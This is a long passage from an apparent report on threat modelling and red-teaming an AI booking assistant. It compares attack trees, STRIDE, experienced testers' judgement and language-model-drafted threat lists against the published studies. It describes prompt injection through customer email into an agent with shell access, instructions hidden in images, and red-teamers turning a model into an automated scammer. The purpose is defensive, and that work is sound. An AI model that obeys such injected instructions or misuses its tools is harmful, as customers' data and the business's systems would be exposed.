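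Every attacker's tree has a branch for manipulating the model. But the publisher of the email plugin could steal the same records without involving Claude, by including code that reads the database password from the workspace. Microsoft's red team found an ordinary weakness of this sort in an AI application that processes videos. The application used an outdated version of a video library, so an attacker could upload a malicious file and potentially reach the company's internal systems.

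Van hamme and colleagues reply that a tree at least makes gaps easy to locate, because an analyst who learns of a new technique can see at once which objectives and scenarios it affects. This is true of missing branches, but an analyst can't spot a missing root by looking at the tree. Catalogues don't help much either, because the analyst consults them only after choosing the scenarios. Shostack suggests checking a tree against STRIDE or an attack library. Schneier suggests giving it to someone else to extend, possibly several times over some months, which is longer than most penetration tests last.

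PASTA has a related weakness in its fourth stage, which prioritizes threats that attackers have already carried out somewhere. According to the textbook chapter, this can miss threats that come from a system's unusual design, though an analyst can still add them.

### Owners who misjudge the impact

The method relies on the owner's answers, which can be wrong. A solo developer may never have lost a database or faced a regulator, and may be reluctant to call a favourite tool dangerous. The case study can't show how often this happens, because its company is invented and no real owner answered the questions.

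A single rating can change the order of the list. The impact table lists accidental corruption of the database as Moderate, but the accident scores 6 because each scenario takes the highest rating given to any threat source, in this case High. With the Moderate rating, it would score 4. Ratings can also fail to separate risks, as when eight of the nine scenarios came out High.

The answers are more reliable when the analyst asks about consequences that the owner can check. For example, a developer can find out how many refunds the payment software would issue and how long it would take to restore yesterday's backup, but could only guess at "How bad would corrupted records be?" PASTA's first stage also helps because it collects legal and contractual requirements, which don't depend on the owner's opinion. The tester should also record who gave each rating and why, so that others can challenge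 it later.

### Trees that grow too large

Shostack considers attack trees very hard to create, despite their appeal. One team drawing trees of threats to elections collected a very large set of issues but failed to sort them into a tree as a group, so individuals had to organise the trees instead. He advises leaving the job to one person or a very close-knit team. He also warns that trees lead to problems that the people drawing them can't fix, such as an attacker who cools a computer's memory chips and removes them.

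Full procedures are larger still. VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling* covers a version that draws on an impact analysis, attack catalogues, vulnerability data and numerical risk models, and describes it as very different from the light version a small team would run.

Nine scenarios and four threat sources give the booking assistant up to 36 combinations. Van hamme and colleagues drop those without a credible motive or path, and they give scores for only three. All of the attackers' trees share the objective of manipulating the model, so an analyst can draw that part once and reuse it, as Schneier recommended for the PGP tree. The trees differ only in the second objective, which is getting data out, making an unauthorised change, or using up resources.

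A tester with ten days could therefore draw the shared part first, ask the owner for the two or three worst outcomes, and add a second objective for each. If the owner named stolen records, corrupted bookings and a stopped platform, three short trees would cover them, with one more branch under corrupted bookings for the accident.

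## The case for relying on experienced testers

Someone has to decide which three attack trees to draw and which branches to leave out, and people who rely on experienced testers think this decision is most of the work. A STRIDE table or a catalogue can yield far more attacks than anyone has time to try, so a useful list has to be short. Testers learn what to leave out by testing similar systems. A beginner can read the same catalogue and still not know which attacks usually fail.

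Making the list also uses up testing time. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professional security testers, who said a penetration test usually takes one or two people five to ten days. Before testing industrial control systems, testers and customers sometimes hold a threat modelling workshop and then carry out only the scenarios they identified there. The workshop and the attacks share the same fixed time, so a tester who can write a good list in a morning has more days left for testing.

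Such a tester might need only a few minutes with the booking assistant's inventory. Strangers can email a model that runs shell commands, and the workspace holds the database password, so the first tests would start from the support inbox. The tester would probably not try to intercept the assistant's traffic to Anthropic, although the STRIDE table has three questions about each of those data flows.

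### What the judgement consists of

Happe and Cito's interviewees had worked for nine years on average, mostly in Central Europe. They often said that intuition guided them when they explored a system, and one compared it to an organ that tingles when something looks fishy. Happe and Cito asked follow-up questions to find out what this intuition was based on.

Experienced testers work partly by recognition. One interviewee looks for vulnerabilities that they have seen and exploited elsewhere. Another looks for the mistakes they used to make when programming in C and C++. Testers also learn examples from hacking competitions and earlier work for the same client.

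Testers also have expectations about particular technologies and teams. Interviewees thought some features, such as file uploads, were very hard to build securely, and one was always happy to find that an application used PHP. A tester who has worked for a client before already knows that client's usual problems.

Experienced testers form a mental model of how a system should behave and look for departures from it. A web tester works out which users may see which records, then logs in as one user and requests another user's data. If nobody has documented the access rules, the tester infers them by probing. Web testers said these authorisation tests took most of their time.

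The last part is a sense of which attacks are worth the effort. One interviewee chooses the attack that would be most cost-effective for a real attacker. Another would attack an unpatched Windows server before trying to decode an unfamiliar industrial protocol.

These skills transfer unevenly to the booking assistant. A web tester would know at once to write in as one customer and ask for another customer's booking. Learning what normal behaviour looks like is harder, because Claude may answer the same email differently each time and an odd reply may not indicate a flaw.

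The interviewees disagreed about whether people can learn this intuition. One said that nobody is born a super hacker, while another said that the best testers they knew had behaved like hackers since kindergarten. Everyone agreed that practice helps, but Happe and Cito left open whether intuition can be learned, and a few remarks can't settle it. The interviewees did name earlier tests, competitions and programming as sources of intuition, and a trainee can do all three.

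### Following the work that the system does

Experts' threat modelling sessions can look untidy. In *There are rabbit holes I want to go down*, Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024) observed twelve specialists in medical-device security. Each reviewed two of three invented devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer. For each device, they had diagrams and up to 30 minutes to think aloud, with no prescribed method.

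Only seven of the 24 reviews went through the diagram in order, six by component and one by connected pairs of components. Six others followed particular uses of the device from end to end. The remaining eleven mixed these approaches or had no clear structure. Half of the specialists changed approach between their two devices. Some began with a defence, such as hardware limits on the insulin pump's dose, before naming anything that could go wrong.

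Experience also helped with unfamiliar devices. One specialist who knew nothing about surgical robots suspected that the robot's cart had open network ports, because manufacturers tend to leave some open for updates. A consultant preferred to work flexibly because the formal process ruled out "rabbit holes" they wanted to explore.

Following a workflow also helped with setting priorities. One specialist began with the surgical robot's main job of turning the surgeon's movements at a workstation into small movements of the robot and sending video back to the surgeon. Anything this workflow needed became a high priority, because the device is useless without it. A server that only analysed data in the background mattered less, since it couldn't affect what the robot did to the patient.

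The booking assistant's workflows include answering support email, deploying fixes and changing bookings. The developer could quickly say which of them the business can't do without. By following a support email from the inbox to the reply, the tester traces the route an attack would take. The weakness is that the reviewer has to think of every workflow. Someone who listed only these three might miss installing plugin updates, through which a malicious publisher could get in.

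Thompson and colleagues didn't test whether flexible reviews find more than orderly ones, which would require controlled comparisons. The specialists also worked without their usual colleagues and tools, though all of them said they used a flexible approach in their real work.

### What experienced people overlook

None of the twelve specialists went back to look for gaps in their own threat model. Only two mentioned that one attack could harm many patients at once, although the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to analyse this. A tester who follows one customer's email through the booking assistant could similarly forget that a single database command can affect every business on the platform.

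Happe and Cito suspect that their interviewees' experience is a biased sample. Testers find vulnerabilities where they look, and each discovery draws more attention to the same area, which leads to more discoveries there. Vulnerabilities elsewhere never become part of anyone's experience. Interviewees also said that recently reading about an exploit could prompt them to look for it, so their list of risks may reflect recent news more than the system being tested.

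Working from memory is riskier for people with less security experience. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, interviewed 25 developers of open-source software, who had been doing this work for almost thirteen years on average. Almost all of them considered threats only as they came to mind. Some constantly asked themselves how they would attack the code they were writing. Others relied on threats they knew by heart, which one developer called "mostly common sense". A few relied only on prior knowledge, and Kaur and colleagues think this may cause them to miss threats.

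Experienced testers may be able to rely on memory for software such as cryptographic libraries, whose typical threats are well known. Memory is less reliable for AI agents, because researchers keep finding new ways to attack them.

The developers avoided structured methods for several reasons. Many open-source contributors are volunteers with little spare time, and some developers doubted that STRIDE would help anyone without security expertise. One had seen people tick every box in a framework and wrongly conclude they were secure, and recommended having an expert critique the work. This is a good argument for experienced testers, because a procedure can include a question about whether someone could raise their privileges, but answering it requires knowing how that happens. It is a weaker argument for the developers' own habits, which are as flexible as an expert's but often lack the security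 experience. Kaur and colleagues didn't measure how well either approach works.

### Pressure from the organisation

A tester may know which risk matters most and still leave it off the list. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. More than half had under a year's experience, and their work was mostly about harmful content, so the interviews are better evidence about workplaces than about expertise.

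One tester's team got into the system behind a weather prediction product and paused its sensors. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop because they wanted the defending team to win. Another tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders should win. Testing often began after development had finished, when a serious flaw could delay the launch.

Sometimes someone other than the tester decided what to test. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. A test like this can find only problems that the people who wrote the list had already thought of.

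Closeness to the developers can also narrow a tester's ideas. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for bugs along the same lines, where the model is already defended. Happe and Cito's interviewees overwhelmingly wanted more information about their targets, because it saves time and may improve coverage. These views are compatible if the tester gets the documents but stays independent of the team that wrote them.

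### Where Microsoft's red team needs people

Microsoft's AI red team automates much of its work, including writing variations of prompts and scoring replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to set priorities, design attacks that combine several parts of a system, and define new kinds of harm.

Defining new kinds of harm matters most when a model can do something that earlier ones couldn't. When the team thought a new model might be unusually persuasive, it considered how a scammer would use that. The testers persuaded the model to accept a scammer's goal and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, creating an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation. Existing safety benchmarks measure harms that people have already described, so they would be unlikely to suggest this test.

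People also have to interpret many of the results. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, a language model can judge whether a reply contains hate speech but is less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, so the team brings in specialists. Cultural knowledge matters too, because what counts as harmful can depend on the country. When the red team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, safety training done only in English worked surprisingly well in the other three languages. This is encouraging evidence about refusals, but it doesn't show that the testers asked about everything a Chinese or Spanish reader would find harmful.

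### When intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) provides a way to judge these claims. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied people, such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the same signs usually mean the same thing, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

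Machine-learning security meets the conditions only in part. The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements:

| Area | Do the same signs keep their meaning? | Does the tester get prompt feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws, such as outdated libraries | Mostly | Yes |
| Prompt injection and misuse of tools | Yes for where to attack, less so for which wording works | Yes, but one failure proves little |
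| Evasion | Mostly within one type of model | Yes, if the tester can send queries |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Hard to know | Rarely, because the effect may appear only after retraining |
| Distress or offence caused by a model's replies | Varies between people and cultures | Rarely, because the effect on users may appear later |

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw a similar contrast between the first and last rows. Testers can usually reproduce ordinary vulnerabilities, and can explain them and judge their severity fairly easily. A harmful reply may not appear again, nobody may know why the prompt produced it, and people may disagree about whether it is harmful.

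Even in ordinary security, some of a veteran tester's experience is about systems that are now rare. Web testers told Happe and Cito that they seldom see injection attacks that were common ten years earlier, because modern programming frameworks prevent them automatically.

For the prompt injection row, an experienced tester's advice on where to start, such as the booking assistant's support email, is more trustworthy than a prediction that a certain phrase will succeed. The danger of giving powerful tools to a model that reads strangers' text has stayed the same from one model to the next, but the wording that gets past a particular model may stop working after an update.

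The bigger problem is that testers get little feedback on the risks they leave off the list. They soon find out whether an attack they tried has worked, but if an omission was a mistake, the only sign may be a breach two years later at a company they no longer work for. Meanwhile, they see many omissions that have no apparent consequences. The case for experienced testers depends heavily on their knowing what to leave out, which is the skill they get the least feedback on, so it makes sense to trust them more when they add a risk than when they remove one. Testers who also investigate break-ins, or who read other people's findings about the same system, get some of the missing feedback.

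### Two kinds of experience

Testing machine-learning systems requires knowledge of both security and machine learning, and few people have long experience in both. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that testing only the model may not reveal vulnerabilities in the finished product, and that testing that ignores databases, input filters and other ordinary components will probably miss important vulnerabilities.

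A security tester without machine-learning knowledge could treat the booking assistant's model as a sealed component and test only what surrounds it. They would find the database password in the workspace, but they might try one crude prompt injection by email, see Claude refuse it, and stop testing for prompt injection. They might also not think to hide instructions in a picture. Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts both images and text, and found that it usually refused direct written requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on an image.

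A machine-learning specialist without security experience might spend the ten days computing the best possible adversarial input and never open the workspace folder or ask what the email plugin can read. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work just as well as computing such an input. They also cite research on web pages that had evaded a phishing detector, where attackers used simple tricks such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

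| | Likely to notice | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security tester | Stored passwords, weak access rules, outdated software | Variation between attempts, hidden instructions in images, corrupted training data |
| Machine-learning specialist | Ways to mislead the model, leaks from training data | Routes that bypass the model, such as the plugin or the database password |
| Someone who knows the business | Which errors would cause refunds or legal trouble | How an attacker could cause them |

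The last row is easy to neglect. The medical-device specialists knew both security and their industry, yet the most experienced of them said they couldn't think about safety and security at the same time and had to switch between them. Subject experts may also misjudge an AI product. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked on a therapy chatbot, and psychologists had supplied standard questionnaires for it. The questionnaires were sound, but users often found them confusing or unsatisfactory when a chatbot sent them, and the team had to shorten them.

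For a ten-day test with two testers, it therefore makes sense to choose people with different backgrounds and to ask the owner to help them draw up the list. Their different backgrounds help only if both testers contribute to the whole list. If the machine-learning specialist covers Claude and the security tester covers everything else, it may be that neither traces an injected command from one part to the other.

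Clients also struggle to tell whether a tester has the right experience. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and other fields ranked possible improvements. Specifications for top-tier AI red teaming came second for cost-effectiveness. Three people on the paper work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from this recommendation. The recommendation is still sensible. Without such specifications, a client can ask which systems the testers have attacked, what they found, and how much of that work involved language models with access to tools.

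### Making judgement checkable

The simplest check is to make testers write down their reasons. Kaur and colleagues found that about half of the open-source developers they studied mainly recorded threats as separate entries in a public issue tracker, where nobody could see the whole threat model. One developer kept the documentation on a private hard drive. A tester's reasons can be just as hard to see if the client receives only a finished list.

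A useful entry contains the decision, the sign that prompted it and the fact that would reverse it. Three entries for the booking assistant might read:

| Decision | Reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the support email first | Any customer can write to a model that runs commands | The developer requires approval for every command |
| Test Telegram commands from strangers only briefly | The developer says that only one account can send instructions | A message from another account gets a reply |
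| Leave out theft of the model | Anthropic holds it, and anyone can pay to query it | The developer starts training a private model |

The second entry relies on a claim by the developer, which the tester can check in a few minutes.

Testers can also write down their predictions. If a tester expects an emailed instruction to succeed in at least five of twenty attempts and it succeeds in none, they can correct their own judgement as well as their estimate of the risk. A record of such predictions over several engagements would show where a tester's intuition is good and would supply some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein ask for.

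Independent lists are another check. Two testers read the same inventory and each write a list before discussing it. Risks that appear on only one list deserve a conversation, because one tester may have seen something the other missed or may have misunderstood the system. (Whether the testers give the same risk the same rating is a separate problem.)

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both testers missed. Suppose one tester lists 12 risks, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second tester found half of the first tester's risks. If the second tester also found about half of all risks, there are about 20 in total. The two lists contain 16 different risks, so both testers missed about four. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

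The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that the testers work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Two people with the same training tend to notice the same obvious risks, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of missing risks too low. The estimate is best treated as a minimum, though using testers from different backgrounds makes it a little more realistic.

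Outside review helps because people rarely search for gaps in their own work, as the medical-device study showed. Happe and Cito's interviewees already ask colleagues for help and use checklists and automatic scans to catch what they forget, particularly as attention fades. One said their motivation on web tests drops after three or four days. Every web tester in the study combined exploration with a checklist or standard, so in practice experienced testers use both judgement and procedure.

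The reviewer should see the inventory before the list, because someone who reads a colleague's list first will probably check whether its entries make sense and may not notice that it omits, for example, plugin updates. A reviewer from outside the owner's company is also freer to ask why a risk disappeared after a meeting with the developers.

The security team of one large open-source project passes on experience through a checklist for developers to use when they review code. The team based the checklist on a structured threat model that it made with help from outside auditors. When somebody reports a vulnerability, the team often checks whether the list needs a new entry. A testing firm could do the same with its own lists by asking clients, a year after a test, what had gone wrong and comparing the answers with the risks that its testers had left out.

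## The case for having language models draft the list

Few testers know both security and machine learning well, but a language model's training covers much of the published work on attacks in both fields. A tester can give the model the whole inventory, including the parts that a tired person would skim. Drafting with a model is also faster. Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) report in *Auspex* that their tool produces a threat model in minutes, while the manual process takes weeks or months.

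A language model can also write more specific threats than a rule-based tool. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues) compares the two on a system with face recognition. The rule-based tool applies the STRIDE table and reports "User can be spoofed". The language model wrote that an attacker could get past the face check with a high-quality photograph or video of the user, which a tester could try right away.

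Drafts take little effort to produce, so a tester can also replace them when the system changes. If the booking platform's developer turned on the sandbox, the tester could edit that line of the inventory and generate a new list the same day. But a model may give a different list each time, so a threat may be missing from the new list by chance. It is safer to generate several lists from each version of the inventory and compare the threats that keep appearing. The prompt should stay fixed too, because, as Shostack + Friends' *Appsec Roundup* (2025) warns, very small changes in wording strongly affect a language model's output.

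### Auspex

Crossman and colleagues built Auspex at the bank JPMorgan Chase. They asked its threat modellers how they work and wrote the answers into a series of prompts, a technique they call tradecraft prompting. Each prompt includes what the model wrote in response to earlier ones:

1. The user uploads an architecture diagram. A model that can read images describes the components, entry points, data flows, security boundaries and outside dependencies.
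2. The model condenses this description, then lists the features that deserve most attention, then lists the components that the threat model must cover.
3. It combines all of this into one description of the system.
4. The user chooses a role for the model, such as cloud security analyst, and the prompt for that role makes it write a list of threats.
5. Further prompts label each threat with its STRIDE categories and with the property it endangers (confidentiality, integrity or availability).

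The user can correct the text between steps, which matters because every later step builds on the first description. If the model missed the arrow from the booking assistant's shell to the database, it would probably never list the theft of bookings through the shell.

Crossman and colleagues tested Auspex with GPT-4-Turbo on diagrams of eight real banking systems. For each system, the expert who had already modelled its threats by hand reviewed the result. The eight lists held 246 threats, and the experts called 142 of them realistic. They marked 85, about a third, as false positives, meaning threats that were impossible or not really threats. Most of the experts still thought using Auspex alongside human expertise improved the work.

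The evaluation doesn't show what Auspex missed. Crossman and colleagues decided not to check its output against the experts' own threat models because the experts' methods weren't standardised. The experts also volunteered and worked for the same bank, which may have made them more lenient. For seven of the eight systems, they corrected none of the model's category labels. Crossman and colleagues take this as a sign that the labels were good, though busy experts may have spent little effort on them.

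### ASTRIDE

ASTRIDE adds a category for attacks on AI agents to STRIDE and automates the analysis. Three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, separately examine a diagram of the system and list threats, each with the affected component, a severity and a suggested defence. OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss then compares the three lists, resolves conflicts and writes the final version.

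Using three models resembles asking three testers for independent lists, but the models are less independent than they seem because Bandara and colleagues trained them all on the same software-generated examples, about 1,200 in total. Any kind of threat missing from those examples is likely to be missing from all three lists.

Bandara and colleagues support their claims with sample outputs. On one diagram of an AI agent, Llama-3.2 Vision at first found only prompt injection. After the extra training it also found context poisoning and unsafe use of tools. The researchers also plot the model's error during training and acknowledge that the curves suggest overfitting. They conclude that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", but they give no accuracy figure or comparison with an expert's list to support this.

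### Generating threats in bulk

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, used generative AI to produce far more threats than a person could. They first assembled an 86-chapter technical description of systems in which several AI agents work together. For each component, connection and way of operating in the description, they prompted a model to look for threats and explain why each differed from the known risks of a single AI system. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats.

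A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI then reviewed the candidates, and revised or removed those that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. Nguyen and colleagues organised the results into 193 main items. They report about 1,700 threats both before and after the review, so a reader can't tell how many the reviewer rejected. They also didn't compare the result with a list that experts had written without AI. They used their list to score 16 security frameworks, which makes sense only if the list is sound.

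Some items are specific enough to be useful. In one, a person is asked to approve "Update customer record" on a screen that hides the database command that will run. In another, an attacker submits a dangerous request on a Friday to a system that approves requests automatically if nobody answers within two hours. Both would matter if the booking platform's developer began approving the assistant's commands, a change that most reviewers would expect only to reduce risk.

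Checking 1,700 candidate threats at two minutes each would take about 57 hours, most of a ten-day test. Auspex's lists of 28 to 35 threats suit a tester better.

### Benchmarks against experts and known flaws

Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, made the most direct comparison with people. They compared 56 threat models, which six tools generated for two applications with biometric login, with four baselines representing human novices and experts. The generated threats resembled the human ones to some extent, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. The prompting method affected the results about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

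*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found some plausible threats that weren't on the list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work. This kind of benchmark may also count a real threat as an error if the experts overlooked it.

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, avoided this by using applications deliberately built with security flaws. They tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on GPT-5, against Microsoft's rule-based threat modelling tool. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

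On a cloud application with seven known flaws, ThreMoLIA covered all seven and Microsoft's tool four. The second application was a bank with 63 flaws, ten of them in its AI customer support:

| Tool and input | Flaws covered, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documents | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documents | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two lists merged | 58 |

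ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all ten flaws in the AI customer support system, while Microsoft's tool missed them all. This is the most encouraging result for anyone testing the booking assistant, because that assistant also answers customers' messages.

The test measured only coverage, so tools weren't penalised for listing threats that didn't apply. ThreMoLIA automatically removes suspected hallucinations, but Adamov and colleagues left the details for a later paper. GPT-5 may also have seen these public applications during training. The researchers renamed both to reduce that risk, though a model might still recognise the designs. *ACSE-Eval* (2025), a benchmark of threat modelling for cloud infrastructure, raises the same concern that many security tests fail to distinguish memorisation from understanding.

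The results from the two kinds of benchmark may conflict less than they seem to. Training applications mostly contain well-known flaws, and a model can be good at recognising those while missing the unusual threats that an expert finds. GPT-5 is also newer than o1 and o3, which are newer than GPT-4-Turbo, so better models may explain part of the difference. Since stronger models than GPT-5 now exist, the 58 of 63 result may understate what a current tool can do.

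### Can people pick out the wrong entries?

Supporters of model-written drafts can accept that many entries will be wrong, as long as reviewers remove them. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes the design of an experiment on this review step. It is a registered report, which means that researchers publish their plan before they collect the main data. The plan was to recruit practitioners, but the figures below come from the pilot, with 41 master's students.

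Each student judged ten threats to a GitHub repository and ten to a Kubernetes cloud deployment, of which half were real and half bogus. One bogus threat claimed that an attacker with no account could submit code to the repository, which GitHub's branch protection prevents. Some students had a data-flow diagram, some could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for advice, some had both and some had neither. On average they accepted:

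| Help available | Real threats, of 10 | Bogus threats, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

The model's advice led students to accept more threats, both real and bogus. Students with both aids accepted nearly as many bogus threats as real ones. All 21 students who had the model accepted its first answer, and only two of them had hands-on security experience.

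The groups held about ten students each, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is far weaker than current models, so the exact numbers mean little. The habit of accepting the first answer is more worrying, because a better model's mistakes are more convincing. A novice who asks one model to check another's list may end up with a longer list and no better idea of which entries are real.

A diagram may not help much either. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students a mix of real and fabricated threats to judge, with no advice from a model. Among students who had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between parts of a system, also having a data-flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they judged the threats, though they rated it as more useful.

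### Generic threats and invented parts

Threats listed by a language model can be true in general but useless for a particular system. In an example from Verreydt and colleagues, ChatGPT warned that attackers might repeatedly guess the numbers that represent a face, and recommended limiting login attempts. Another tool, STRIDE GPT, listed the logging of every login attempt as a threat, although logging is a defence. Verreydt and colleagues consider an entry useful if it identifies a design flaw and a fix, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system.

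Poor structure can be harder to notice than a wrong fact. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* criticises a threat model that Claude wrote for a small web application. Its list of assets mixed things worth stealing, such as the user database, with attack methods and consequences. Shostack found the threat model credible enough to convince a non-expert but hard to act on. He also objects that it started from assets and attackers, but this objection is less persuasive because MATRA starts from assets and produces a usable list.

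A model can also describe parts that the system doesn't have. For example, the process at the centre of the booking assistant is called the gateway, and a model could mistake it for an API gateway, a common product that checks logins and limits traffic. It might then list attacks on a login page that doesn't exist or, worse, lower the rating of email attacks because it assumed that the gateway filtered them.

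### Shared blind spots

The last section used the overlap between two testers' lists to estimate how many risks both had missed. That estimate can be much too low when one model produces both lists, as happened with the bank application. ThreMoLIA's last two lists covered 54 and 52 flaws, and 58 when merged, so 48 flaws were on both. The calculation gives 54 × 52 ÷ 48, or 58.5 flaws in total, which suggests that the merged list was almost complete, but it missed five. The lists overlapped so much because the same model tends to find and overlook the same things.

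Different models can also miss the same threats. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested several models on classifying threats to 5G networks. Almost all labelled eavesdropping on one internal connection as information disclosure only, and left out the spoofing and tampering that can follow.

Newer models still share some gaps. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) covers GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 reviewing code, so its evidence on threat modelling is indirect. Without special tools, none of the models could match library version numbers to databases of known flaws. A model drafting threats for the booking assistant could therefore miss the published flaw that lets a malicious link take over some versions of OpenClaw, even if the inventory lists the version number.

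Language models are also weak at connecting the steps of an attack. *ACaM* (2026) scored how well Claude Sonnet and Opus reconstructed threat chains in AI agents, using seven facts about each chain. The two models scored about 0.9 overall, but language models missed the fact recording the chain itself 40% of the time, compared with 7% for the paper's own tool. The theft of customer records through the booking assistant is such a chain.

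Asking a model to grade the draft doesn't solve this. *ThreatForest* (2026) used a panel of language models to score its attack trees and acknowledges that a grader can share blind spots with the model that wrote the text.

### Sending the inventory to a vendor

The booking assistant's inventory records where the database password is and that shell commands run without approval or monitoring, which would be useful to an attacker. A tester who pastes the inventory into a commercial chatbot gives another company a copy, which the client may not have agreed to.

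The two companies can settle this before the test starts by agreeing which provider the tester may use, how long that provider keeps the text and whether it trains on it. The tester never needs to include the passwords themselves. Removing the client's name helps only a little, because the design is what an attacker would want to know.

Running a model on the tester's own computers avoids the problem. Bandara and colleagues did this for ASTRIDE's vision models, which they compressed to run on modest hardware. But a weaker model may produce a worse list, and ThreatForest's developers expect their prompts would need reworking for a substantially weaker one.

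### What the reviewer must add

The reviewer should read the inventory first, as they would when checking a colleague's list. Writing down the main risks before opening the draft also helps.

The reviewer can then trace every entry to specific lines of the inventory. An entry stays if the component exists and the attacker has the access that the attack requires. These invented entries for the booking assistant show the kinds of correction to expect:

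| Draft entry | What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's email makes the assistant send out other people's bookings | Customers write text that Claude reads, and the assistant replies to them | Keep, and write out every step |
| An attacker poisons the company's training data | The developer trains no model | Remove, and record the reason |
| An attacker guesses passwords on the gateway's login page | The inventory lists no such page | Ask the developer, then remove if there is none |
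| The email plugin may have vulnerabilities | The entry gives no version or known flaw | Look up the version and rewrite |

The owner still has to rate the impact of each outcome, because the model can only guess whether the developer has a recent backup or which customers would leave after a leak. Finally, the reviewer should look for risks that span several entries and for areas with no entries. With a list of about 30 threats, two testers could do this in a day, leaving most of the engagement for attacks.

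## Whether a fixed procedure finds more of the risks that matter

Testers can remove wrong entries from a draft list of risks much more easily than they can notice missing ones. Researchers have tried to measure both kinds of error by having people analyse a system and then scoring their lists. Most of these experiments are on STRIDE.

### Marking a list

The experiments use three measures:

- *Precision* is the share of the entries on a list that are correct.
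- *Recall* is the share of the system's real threats that appear on the list.
- *Productivity* is the number of correct threats per hour of work.

Suppose the booking assistant faces 50 threats, and a team spends five hours on it and lists 20, of which 15 are correct. The team's precision is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Its recall is 15 ÷ 50, or 0.30, and its productivity is three correct threats an hour.

When precision is low, a team spends testing days on attacks that can't work. Low recall is more dangerous because nobody notices the missed threats. None of the three measures accounts for how serious a threat is, so a team that finds ten trivial threats can score better than one that finds three that could close the business.

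Someone also has to decide which entries are correct and, to calculate recall, how many threats there really are. Tuma and Mbaka (2022) point out in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* that the quality of a threat analysis has no formal definition. Researchers therefore write their own reference lists of threats, and the scores depend heavily on those lists.

### Students using STRIDE

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), observed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the first two years of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams to analyse the design of a newspaper's online publishing system. They had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish at home. Each team could choose which part of the system to cover.

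The answer key came from the students' handbook, which contains 12 trees of typical threats. Two of the researchers decided which of these applied to the system. An entry was correct if it matched one of them, fitted the stated assumptions (no login checks, no logs and no encryption) and described something realistic. A threat counted as missed if it was in the trees but the team gave no example of it. Recall therefore measures how well a team covered the handbook's threats, and a real threat outside the handbook counted as neither found nor missed.

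On average, a team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. Teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up.

The teams' results varied widely. One found 8 threats and missed 52, while another found 53 and missed 2, although its diagram was the smallest, with seven elements. Teams that spent longer didn't find more correct threats. The variation weakens the case for recommending a fixed procedure on the grounds that it gives repeatable results, though the teams' different choices of what to analyse may explain some of it.

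The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty and, according to Scandariato and colleagues, didn't realise how much they had missed. Professionals may also find this hard to judge. Mbaka and Tuma write in their 2024 plan for an experiment that threat analysis lacks a "definition of done", so practitioners keep rechecking the material to reassure themselves that they haven't overlooked anything.

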